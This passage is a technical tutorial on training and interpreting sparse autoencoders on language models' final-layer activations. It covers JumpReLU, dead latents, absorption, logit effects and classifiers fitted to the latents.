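**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 3 when its feature is present, but often 0.5 when it is absent. A ReLU would output the 0.5. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes this false activation but also reduces the 3 to 2.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 sets the 0.5 to zero and leaves the 3 unchanged.

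The thresholds are hard to train, because a tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually changes nothing at all. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, get around this by working with the average loss over all embeddings, which does change smoothly:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{(average loss)}}{\partial \theta_i} = (\Delta_i - \lambda)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and $\Delta_i$ is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off there. When $\Delta_i$ exceeds the penalty $\lambda$, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold; when it is smaller, training raises the threshold. The batch estimate of this gradient uses only the positions whose pre-activation falls within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. A very narrow window gives noisy estimates because it contains too few positions,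 while a wide one gives biased estimates. A width of 0.001 worked well once the data had been scaled to a mean square of 1.

JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations after layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42 at least as well as TopK autoencoders, and often slightly better. Both methods produced more latents active on over 10% of tokens than the gated design did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,072.

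The remaining difficulty with JumpReLU is hitting a chosen L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training until L0 reaches the target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead penalises L0's distance from a target of 256, and adds noise to the pre-activations. At the two noisiest settings, L0 was 122 and 203. Ordinary training has no such noise, but these misses are still a reason to report the L0 an SAE reached rather than its target.

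These comparisons between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all used earlier layers. TopK or BatchTopK is the simpler choice for a first final-layer SAE, because a known L0 makes it much easier to judge the effect of every other setting.

### Choosing the width and k

A wider dictionary and a larger $k$ both lower the error, and Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to how much. For TopK SAEs five sixths of the way through GPT-4, with $m$ latents of which $k$ are active:

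$$\mathrm{FVU} = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln m - 0.042 \ln k \ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The formula gives these values:

| | 32,768 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 32$ | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| $k = 128$ | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Quadrupling $k$ at 32,768 latents lowers the FVU by 0.08. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide lowers it by 0.11 or 0.12. The second term doesn't contain $m$, so with $k = 32$ the FVU would stay above 0.20 however wide the dictionary was. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the vector may be unstructured noise, which directions can't capture efficiently.

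These numbers won't carry over to the final layer of another backbone, but one can apply the same method there by training a few small SAEs, fitting the trend and deciding whether a wider one is worth the extra compute. Gao and colleagues also found that larger backbones need wider dictionaries to reach the same error with the same $k$.

A wider dictionary can lower the FVU without improving the latents, and a large $k$ more obviously makes them worse. In GPT-2 small ($d = 768$), many latents were active at a large share of positions once $k$ reached 256, and especially at 512. The dictionary had begun to resemble a list of the directions of greatest variance, and the latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

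Within the usual range, the best $k$ depends on the purpose. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined latents that detect the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B. At a low L0, these latents were rarely wrong when active but missed many cases, while a higher L0 caught more cases and produced more false alarms. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25, which include the last block. Chanin and colleagues warn against using these results to choose a best L0, because they varied a lot between letters.

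There is reason to choose a higher $k$ for next-token prediction. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Averaged over the layers, raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the next-token loss, a benefit that choosing $k$ by FVU alone would have missed.

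### Learning rate and amount of text

Gao and colleagues report that the highest learning rate at which training converges falls with the square root of the dictionary's width $m$, so a dictionary four times as wide needs about half the learning rate. The number of training tokens needed grows more slowly than the width, roughly as $m^{0.6}$ in GPT-2 small, so four times the width takes about 2.3 times as many tokens. In their sweep over dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents, training to convergence took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens, depending on the width and learning rate.

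Few people train for that long. Bussmann and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of 4,096. Brzozowski and Chung used 50 million tokens for most of their experiments, and training each SAE took about 13 minutes on one H100 processor. A short run also calls for a higher learning rate. Gao and colleagues found that the best rate for a limited compute budget was about four times the best rate for training to convergence.

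The recipe of He and colleagues is a reasonable starting point for $h^L$, though it isn't tuned to that layer, because they used the same settings for the output of every block, including the last. They trained on batches of 20,480 tokens, raised the learning rate gradually to 0.0002 over the first 1,000 steps, and phased in the sparsity penalty over the first 2,000 steps.

### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. With TopK, this happens because a latent outside the top $k$ at a given position adds nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder row and decoder direction get no gradient from that position. If it misses the top $k$ at every position, it gets no gradient that could reactivate it.

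Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. When they did nothing to prevent this, up to 90% of latents died. Losing that many wastes most of the computation and leaves the dictionary much narrower than its nominal width.

They found two effective remedies. One is to start with encoder rows parallel to the directions, as described above. The other is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents on whatever the living ones have missed. At each position, it takes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, usually 512 of them, and uses these to approximate $e$:

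$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32} \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{dead}} z_i\, d_i$$

The dead latents now get a gradient that moves them towards directions the dictionary lacks. This adds about 10% to the computation. With both remedies, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues used an older remedy called resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights.

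The limit of 10 million tokens may be too short for the final layer. A latent that promotes a very rare token might be useful only once in 20 million positions, so it would count as dead, and the auxiliary loss would keep pushing it towards something else. A longer limit avoids this if there is enough training text to support it.

### Reading the training curves

Most problems show up in the FVU, L0 and share of dead latents on held-out documents. At the final layer, tracking the next-token loss as well takes little extra compute.

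| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The error jumps or becomes undefined | Learning rate too high for the width | A lower rate, or a cap on the size of the gradient |
| The share of dead latents keeps rising | Many latents never reach the top $k$ | Auxiliary loss, encoder rows that start parallel to the directions |
| Multiplying all reconstructions by 1.05 lowers the error | Shrinkage from an L1 penalty | A smaller $\lambda$ or another method |
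| L0 settles far from its target | Unsuitable $\lambda$ | Automatic adjustment of $\lambda$ |
| Many latents are active at over 10% of positions | $k$ too close to $d$ | A smaller $k$ |
| FVU is much worse on held-out documents | Too little text, reused too often | More documents |

SAEs normally have a few very active latents. In GPT-2 small at layer 8, the two most active latents were the same in every SAE that Gao and colleagues examined. Each was active at over a third of positions. One was more active towards the end of the text and the other towards the beginning.

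### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can pass all of these checks and still have misleading latents. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a feature with one latent in a narrow dictionary may have several in a wider one, so that "mathematics" becomes "algebra", "geometry" and so on. They called this feature splitting, and it is often harmless. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate, easily recognised latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with an uppercase "L".

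Feature absorption causes more trouble. In an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S". It was active on most of them but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the first's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that feature. When they removed the "starts with S" part from the second latent, it no longer had much effect on the model's ability to spell the word.

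Training for sparsity encourages the autoencoder to fold "starts with S" into the latent for "short". Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for everything else about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. A dictionary with $s$ and $t$ needs two active latents to reconstruct $s + t$. A dictionary with $s$ and the combined direction $s + t$ reconstructs it just as exactly with one. The L1 penalty is also lower for the second dictionary, because after the combined direction is rescaled to length 1, its latent is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, whereas the two separate latents add up to 2.

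Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the first absorbed the second's direction. In the SAEs they tested on real models, absorption was more common with wider dictionaries and lower L0, and no combination of width and L0 eliminated it.

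Their test for absorption doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has already copied the first-letter information to the position where it is used. We therefore don't know how common absorption is at the final layer. The argument from sparsity applies there too. For example, a latent for "a verb comes next" could stop activating when one particular verb is likely. This would mislead someone who reads the latents one by one or builds a classifier on only a few of them, but it would not harm predictions made from the full reconstruction, which still contains the absorbed direction.

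*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* tries to reduce absorption by breaking up the token combinations that cause it. The method replaces 30% of the tokens at random with "..." before the text enters the backbone, then trains the SAE on the resulting vectors. The experiments used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and a variant of BatchTopK that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

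At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score (where 100 would mean no absorption) from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma, while explained variance fell by less than one percentage point. At higher L0 there was less absorption to remove. In Gemma, masking lowered the score from 99.0 to 97.3 at an L0 of 80, and lowered it slightly at 160. Given a drop as large as the one at 80, some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

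Masking looks less attractive for next-token prediction at the final layer. Gaps in the text change the backbone's predictions, so the SAE would use part of its dictionary to represent predictions that the backbone makes only for masked text. An SAE trained with masking should at least be compared on intact text with one trained without it.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings with the same settings but different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that in large SAEs as few as 30% of latents appear in both runs, and that TopK SAEs are especially unstable. Delisle and Tan's middle-layer results are similar, even for latents chosen at random. The two SAEs may reconstruct equally well, so this matters little for prediction, but a latent found in only one run is poor evidence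 about the backbone.

Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of the problem to the fact that a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ. For each latent, they compute an alignment score, $w_i \cdot d_i$, the dot product of its encoder direction $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$. This score must be 1 if a single latent reconstructs a vector perfectly without biases. In standard SAEs on three different models, many latents scored close to 1, but another large group scored close to 0, which means they respond to one direction and write a nearly unrelated one into the reconstruction.

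Their method, aligned training, forces the score to be exactly 1 for every latent. Training adjusts a free vector $v_i$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

This is a much weaker constraint than full tying, and both encoders in the worked example satisfy it. For latent 3, the tied row gives (0.6, 0.8) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1, and the untied row gives (1.67, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1. The encoder can therefore still correct for overlapping directions.

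Aligned training gave promising results at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents, around 20% of the latents were dead. Aligned training reduced this to almost none without an auxiliary loss, and it improved reconstruction at the same L0. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma, it made the dictionaries from different seeds more similar from early in training onwards. The improvements in reconstruction and dead latents were similar in runs with ten times as much text.

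The evidence that aligned latents are more meaningful is weaker. In standard SAEs, the alignment score had a correlation of 0.32 with how well a language model could explain a latent, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. A well-aligned latent can still be hard to interpret, so forcing the score to 1 removes one sign of a bad latent but doesn't guarantee that the latent is meaningful.

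Aligned training adds no settings to tune, so it is easy to try on final-layer embeddings. One way to test whether it helps is to train two SAEs with it and two without, then match each direction in the first dictionary of each pair to the most similar direction in the second. The two runs in a pair need different starting weights as well as different batches. Brzozowski and Chung report that the archetypal SAE, another supposedly stable design, appeared stable because its runs began from the same starting point.

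## Reading each latent as a push on the next token

With an SAE trained on $x$, after the final normalisation, the split of the logits into a constant, the latents' contributions and an error term can be written for one token at a time. If $u_v$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $v$, the backbone's logit for that token is

$$\ell_v = u_v \cdot b + \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{active}} c_i\,(u_v \cdot d_i) + u_v \cdot e$$

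The number $u_v \cdot d_i$ is the logit effect of latent $i$ on token $v$: the change in the token's logit per unit of activation. Sorting a latent's effects gives a list, the same for every text, of the tokens that it raises and lowers most. For GPT-2 small and 16,384 latents, a single matrix multiplication produces all 823 million effects. (A new classifier trained on the latents would learn its own effects instead.)

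### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and two latents are active. Latent A has an activation of 2.0 and logit effects of (1.5, 0.5, −0.2). Latent B has an activation of 0.5 and effects of (−1, 2, 0). The constant term $u_v \cdot b$ is (0, 0, 1), and the reconstruction is perfect.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution of A | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
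| Contribution of B | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Logit | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Probability | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Probability without B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Removing B moves most of the second token's probability to the first. It also changes the third token's probability, although B has no effect on that token's logit, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The direction of this side effect depends on how active B is. Raising B from 0 to 0.5 increases the third token's probability from 0.074 to 0.085, and raising it further to 1.0 reduces it to 0.062. The general rule for a small increase in latent $i$ is

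$$\frac{\partial \ln p_v}{\partial c_i} = u_v \cdot d_i - \sum_w p_w\,(u_w \cdot d_i)$$

A token gains probability only if the latent's effect on it is larger than the latent's average effect across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, so a positive effect doesn't guarantee a gain. Adding the same number to all of a latent's effects wouldn't change the probabilities, so it makes sense to subtract each latent's mean effect before comparing latents.

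Comparing two tokens avoids this problem. The first token's logit is 0.5 higher than the second's. Latent A contributes 2.0 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2.0 to that difference, and latent B contributes 0.5 × (−1 − 2) = −1.5. The odds depend exponentially on these contributions, so A multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Doubling A's activation would raise that factor to about 55. A latent's effect on the prediction can therefore grow from negligible to dominant as its activation increases.

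### Where the sum stops being exact

Anyone who explains a particular prediction with an SAE on $x$ should report the error term $u_v \cdot e$, because this term can be larger than the contribution of the latent they are discussing.

For an SAE on $h^L$, the final normalisation still lies between the latents and the logits. With RMSNorm, the logits of the reconstruction $\hat h$ are

$$\hat\ell_v = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert \hat h \rVert} \left( u_v \cdot (\gamma \odot b) + \sum_i c_i\; u_v \cdot (\gamma \odot d_i) \right)$$

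All latents share the denominator. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and activations 3 and 4, and every entry of $\gamma$ is 1. Their weighted sum, (3, 4), normalises to (0.85, 1.13). Without the first latent, the vector is (0, 4), which normalises to (0, 1.41). The second latent's contribution grows by a quarter, although its activation is the same.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the usual workaround of fixing LayerNorm's standard deviation at its value for the actual input. The contributions then add up to the right total, but they don't exactly predict the effect of removing one of them. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that estimates made this way for attention heads missed the true effect by about 49% on average. The error was zero in a version of the model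 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The estimate should be much better for a latent that adds little to the length of $h^L$.

Each direction of an SAE on $h^L$ needs multiplying by $\gamma$ before applying $W_U$. The directions of an SAE on $x$ already include $\gamma$, so multiplying them by it would apply it twice.

Some models also cap their logits. Gemma 2 replaces each logit $\ell$ with $30 \tanh(\ell/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. A latent that adds 5 to a raw logit raises the capped logit by 4.95 if the raw logit was 0, but by only 2.98 if it was 20. The cap never changes the order of the tokens, and the decomposition still holds for the raw logits.

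### Token lists at different depths

Bricken and colleagues published lists of logit effects for their features in 2023. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, related this calculation to the logit lens, an older technique that applies the output layer to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens it favours. The same technique works on a decoder direction. At a middle layer, however, the result covers only the direction's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effects through later blocks.

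In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted how many latents raise a coherent list of tokens. A list counted as coherent if its ten most strongly raised tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens stood out clearly from the rest of the top 100. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of latents with a coherent list rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% at the last. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the share averaged about a quarter and was higher near both ends of the network.

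The two families probably differ in the early layers because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output. A direction that represents the current token therefore also gives that token a high score as the next one. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and its early latents looked coherent only when Liu and Deng compared the latents' encoder rows with the input embeddings.

The percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the backbone. The pattern across layers hardly changed when they made the thresholds stricter or looser, so the rise towards Llama's last layer is better established than the figure of 50%.

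### First letters and confidence

Some of the clearest output latents are active too often to be called sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and Gemma-2-2B. At layer 25, which is the last block's output, before the final normalisation, they found many latents tied to the first letter of the next token.

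The test for letter latents uses only logit effects. A latent passes if, among either the 100 tokens it raises most or the 100 it lowers most, at least 90% start with the same character, ignoring a leading space. Of the 16,384 latents at layer 25, 114 passed. Of those, 21 were dense, and they made up about a fifth of all dense latents in that SAE. Letter latents were dense only at the last layer.

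One latent was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its 100 most affected tokens started with "r". Others covered longer beginnings such as "br" and were active on only 0.6% of tokens. The broad latents are not firm predictions of the next letter. Sun and colleagues list seven of them, for R, M, T, D, I, U and C, and the shares of positions where they are active add up to 99%. If each were active only when its letter came next, almost no token could start with anything else. They must often be active when a different letter follows, either because they change the prediction only slightly or because they suppress their letter.

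Dense latents seem to come from signals that are nearly always present in the backbone's vectors, which the SAE has to represent, rather than from a flaw in the training method. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the layer-25 vectors and trained a new SAE on what was left. It had far fewer dense latents than an SAE trained after removing the directions of an equal number of sparse latents.

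Most of the latents active on over 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Because activations can't be negative, a single latent can move the vector only one way along a line, so moving it both ways takes two latents. The latents in each pair therefore have nearly opposite effects on the logits.

Another group of dense latents at layer 25 has almost no direct effect on any logit. Sun and colleagues measured what share of each latent's encoder row lay along the ten directions that affect the output layer least. The share exceeded a fifth for only 0.4% of latents, but these made up 40% of the dense ones. The tokens they raised most were mainly odd strings that rarely appeared in the backbone's training data.

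Some of these latents control how confident the prediction is. A component that has no direct effect on the logits still makes $h^L$ longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else. Suppose a model with RMSNorm produces the logits 2.5, 2.0 and 0.6, and a latent adds such a component, perpendicular to the rest of the vector and equally long. The vector becomes 1.41 times as long, so all three logits are divided by 1.41. The probabilities go from 0.57, 0.35 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13.

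The experiments support this mechanism. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of latents, the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell. The change was much smaller when they held the scale of the normalisation fixed. In an SAE on $x$, a latent along one of these directions should hardly affect the prediction, because the rescaling has already happened.

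Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents, and most of their analysis covers one backbone and one type of SAE.

### Latents that describe the input and latents that drive the output

A list of related words can mean that a latent responds to those words in the text or that it makes them more likely to come next. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately for 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Both measures start from the 20 tokens whose logits the latent raises most, according to the logit lens.

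The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent is most active that also appear in its list. For the output score, they gave the backbone a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and increased the latent by ten times the activation of the strongest latent there. They then took the best-ranked token $t$ from the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p\right]_{\text{after}} - \left[\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p\right]_{\text{before}}$$

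In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both.

Two latents in Gemma-2-2B show the difference between a high input score and a high output score. A latent at layer 8 had a list of forms of "primary" and an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it didn't make the model write "primary", but at high strength the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. A latent at layer 22 had a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

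The output score also helped Arad and colleagues choose latents for steering, which means changing a model's output by amplifying a latent. They counted how often words from a latent's list appeared in texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score above 0.9. Filtering by output score also raised the average within the later layers, where it was already about 0.8 without filtering.

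Their headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement needs careful reading, because it compares their filtered SAE results with the SAE scores originally reported by AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The table also shows their own run without filtering, on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| | Layer 20 of 42 | Layer 31 of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
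| SAE, their run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, their run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 compared with an unfiltered run in the same set-up. The rest of the gain came from differences between the two set-ups, and asking the model in the prompt still worked about twice as well.

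The output score would be of little use for an SAE on $x$. Adding a large enough multiple of $d_i$ to $x$ gives nearly all the probability to the token at the top of the latent's list, whether or not the list makes sense, so almost every latent would score high. On $h^L$, the normalisation limits the size of the logits, so the score can still separate latents that strongly affect a few tokens from the others.

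### Anchoring directions to tokens

Instead of looking up each latent's tokens after training, one can train the directions to point at tokens. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, add a term to the training loss that rewards each direction for its cosine similarity to the nearest token embedding:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 - \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_v\, \cos(d_i, w_v)$$

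Here $h$ is the output of a block and $w_v$ is the input embedding of token $v$. The nearest token can change during training, and its string becomes the latent's name at the end. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and one latent per vocabulary token on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. The anchoring cost almost nothing in reconstruction, even after the last block (before the final normalisation):

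| Backbone, last block | Weight $\lambda$ | FVU | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.185 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.0001 | 0.185 | 0.892 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.005 | 0.185 | 0.890 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.386 | 0.630 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0001 | 0.385 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 | 0.385 | 0.639 |

However, the anchoring also worked less well after the last block. In GPT-2 small, between 89% and 94% of directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with some token embedding after each of the first eleven blocks, but only 68.5% did after the last. In Llama, 92.8% did after the first block, but few directions were aligned after the last, and their names were unstable. No direction in an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 small reached 0.8.

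The choice of anchors may explain part of Llama's result. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for input and output, but Llama doesn't, so its last-layer directions had to move towards vectors that the output layer never uses. The rows of $W_U$ would be the natural anchors at the last layer of such a model. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but don't test it.

Forcing every direction to equal a token embedding gave very poor reconstructions. Averaged over layers, the FVU was 1.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.02 in Llama, which is worse than returning the mean vector for every input. The formula for this version has no constant vector $b$, which may account for some of the error.

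Zhang and colleagues warn that a token name "is not a feature explanation". The loss pulls the latents' directions towards tokens, so their alignment is not evidence that the backbone organises its vectors around tokens. The name also gives no information about when the latent is active.

### Checking a list against the rest of the evidence

The tokens a latent raises most can give the wrong idea of its overall effect. Bloom and Lin examined latents at layer 8 of the 12 in GPT-2 small. One latent's top ten tokens suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters after a space, but a histogram of its effects on all tokens showed that it raised words in capitals in general. Another latent's top tokens had no obvious theme, but its histogram fell into two groups, and the latent was raising tokens that don't start with a space.

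They recommend looking at the whole distribution. Most latents have a bell-shaped distribution with a few outliers at the top, which are often related words. Others have a long negative tail and are better understood as suppressing a group of tokens. The bottom of the list is often impossible to interpret, with some exceptions. For example, one latent seemed to promote boys' names, but it also raised titles such as "Mr", and the ten tokens it lowered most were strongly associated with women.

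Bloom and Lin also tested whether a latent promotes the tokens in a given set, such as past-tense verbs, more than other tokens. This test finds broad patterns that a top-ten list misses, but someone has to think of the set first. Overlapping sets also cause confusion. One latent scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs, and many English words can be either.

A single token can have several meanings. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives the example of "bug", which has one row in the output layer for both the insect and the software fault. A latent that raises the logit of "bug" could relate to either. The paper proposes training another SAE on the rows of $W_U$ and splitting each logit into contributions from the features that tokens share, with the reconstruction error listed separately.

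Ablating a latent, or setting it to zero and measuring the change in the output, tests whether the effect predicted from the weights occurs in practice. Liu and Deng ablated 100 latents with coherent lists at each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the text on which each latent was most active. They paired each with a latent of matching norm that was active at the same position but whose list was not coherent. Ablating the coherent latent changed the logit of its associated token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the coherent latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Effects on ordinary text are probably smaller, since the test used the latents' strongest activations.

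The result can depend on how the SAE was trained. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents whose directions closely match the embedding of one token. Deleting them significantly lowered that token's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of backbone, SAE family and layer. In LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, deleting the latent lowered the logit for 88% of the 2,872 latents checked and changed it by more than 0.1 for 70%. Even so, the token returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time. The other SAE families showed much less of this redundancy.

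For an SAE on $x$, the effect of ablating latent $i$ on the raw logits always matches its token list, because ablation changes each logit by exactly $-c_i\,(u_v \cdot d_i)$. Measuring how much the probabilities change on real text is still useful, since a latent with a striking list may rarely be active enough to change them much. For an SAE on $h^L$, running each ablation once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it fixed separates a latent's direct effect on tokens from its effect on confidence. For either SAE, finding out what activates a latent still requires reading the texts in which it is active.

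## Training a next-token classifier on the latents or the reconstruction

The backbone learned its output layer on exact embeddings, so those weights may not be the best for an SAE's reconstructions, which tend to have systematic errors. A new classifier trained on the reconstructions or the latents may predict the next token better than the frozen output layer. But it is a different model, so explaining its predictions does not necessarily explain the backbone's.

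### Fitting the classifier

The backbone and the SAE both stay frozen, and training changes only the new weights. Depending on the input, the classifier's probabilities are

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(A\hat{x} + a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad q = \mathrm{softmax}(M c + a)$$

Here $A$ has one row of $d$ weights for each token in the vocabulary, $M$ has one row of $m$ weights per token, and $a$ adds a constant to each token's logit. Training lowers the cross-entropy between $q$ and a label, either the actual next token or the backbone's whole distribution $p$.

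The true next token is a noisy label because it is only one of the tokens that could have followed. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) groups every occurrence of the same context in a training set and labels the context with the share of times each token followed it, which is zero for most tokens. But almost every long context occurs only once, so its label gives one token a probability of 1, even when a dozen others would have been just as natural.

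Training on the backbone's distribution avoids this noise because it gives a target probability for every token at every position. The loss $-\sum_v p_v \ln q_v$ is then the KL divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier. Once $q$ matches $p$, the gradient is zero at each position, whereas training on the true tokens would keep moving the weights back and forth.

Soft labels (the backbone's probabilities) are the better training target when the goal is a sparse imitation of the backbone, including its mistakes. True tokens are better for predicting text, because they let the classifier learn to correct the backbone where it is regularly wrong.

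A good starting point is $M = W_U W_{\text{dec}}$ and $a = W_U b$, which exactly reproduces the frozen output layer applied to the reconstruction. The loss is convex in the weights, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum from any starting point, but this one saves a lot of time. It also means that if one keeps the weights that do best on a validation set, the refitted classifier can't be worse on that set than the frozen output layer. The final test needs other documents, which neither the SAE nor the classifier has seen.

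All this assumes that the SAE is trained on $x$. If it is trained on $h^L$, its reconstruction should go through the final normalisation before it reaches $A$. Otherwise a linear classifier would have to approximate a nonlinear step, and a poor result would be weak evidence about the SAE.

### What each classifier can represent

Substituting the decoder's formula for $\hat{x}$ shows why a linear classifier on the reconstruction is always a linear classifier on the latents too:

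$$A\hat{x} + a = A(W_{\text{dec}}\, c + b) + a = (A W_{\text{dec}})\, c + (A b + a)$$

A classifier that applies a matrix $A$ to the reconstruction applies $M = A W_{\text{dec}}$ to the latents. The best classifier on the latents is therefore at least as good on the training text as the best one on the reconstruction. It can be better because $A W_{\text{dec}}$ has rank at most $d$, while an unrestricted $M$ does not have this limit. In GPT-2 small, the logits from $\hat{x}$ can vary in at most 768 directions, however many latents there are.

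If the classifier can be any function, no classifier on the latents $c$ or the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ can predict the next token better than the best classifier on the embedding $x$. Both $c$ and $\hat{x}$ are computed from $x$, so a classifier on $x$ can compute either one first and then make the same prediction.

This argument fails for linear classifiers, because the encoder is not linear. Suppose the embedding is a single number that is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. Token A always follows −1 and 1, and token B always follows 0. A linear classifier on $x$ computes A's logit minus B's as $wx + a$, which can't be high at both ends and low in the middle. Its lowest possible loss is 0.64, which it reaches by ignoring $x$ and always giving A a probability of two thirds.

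An SAE with the directions 1 and −1 has latents $c_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $c_2 = \max(-x, 0)$, and it reconstructs $x$ perfectly. A classifier on the latents can set the logit difference to $10(c_1 + c_2) - 5$, which is 5 when A comes next and −5 when B does. Its loss is 0.007. A linear classifier on the reconstruction still can't get below 0.64, because $\hat{x} = x$.

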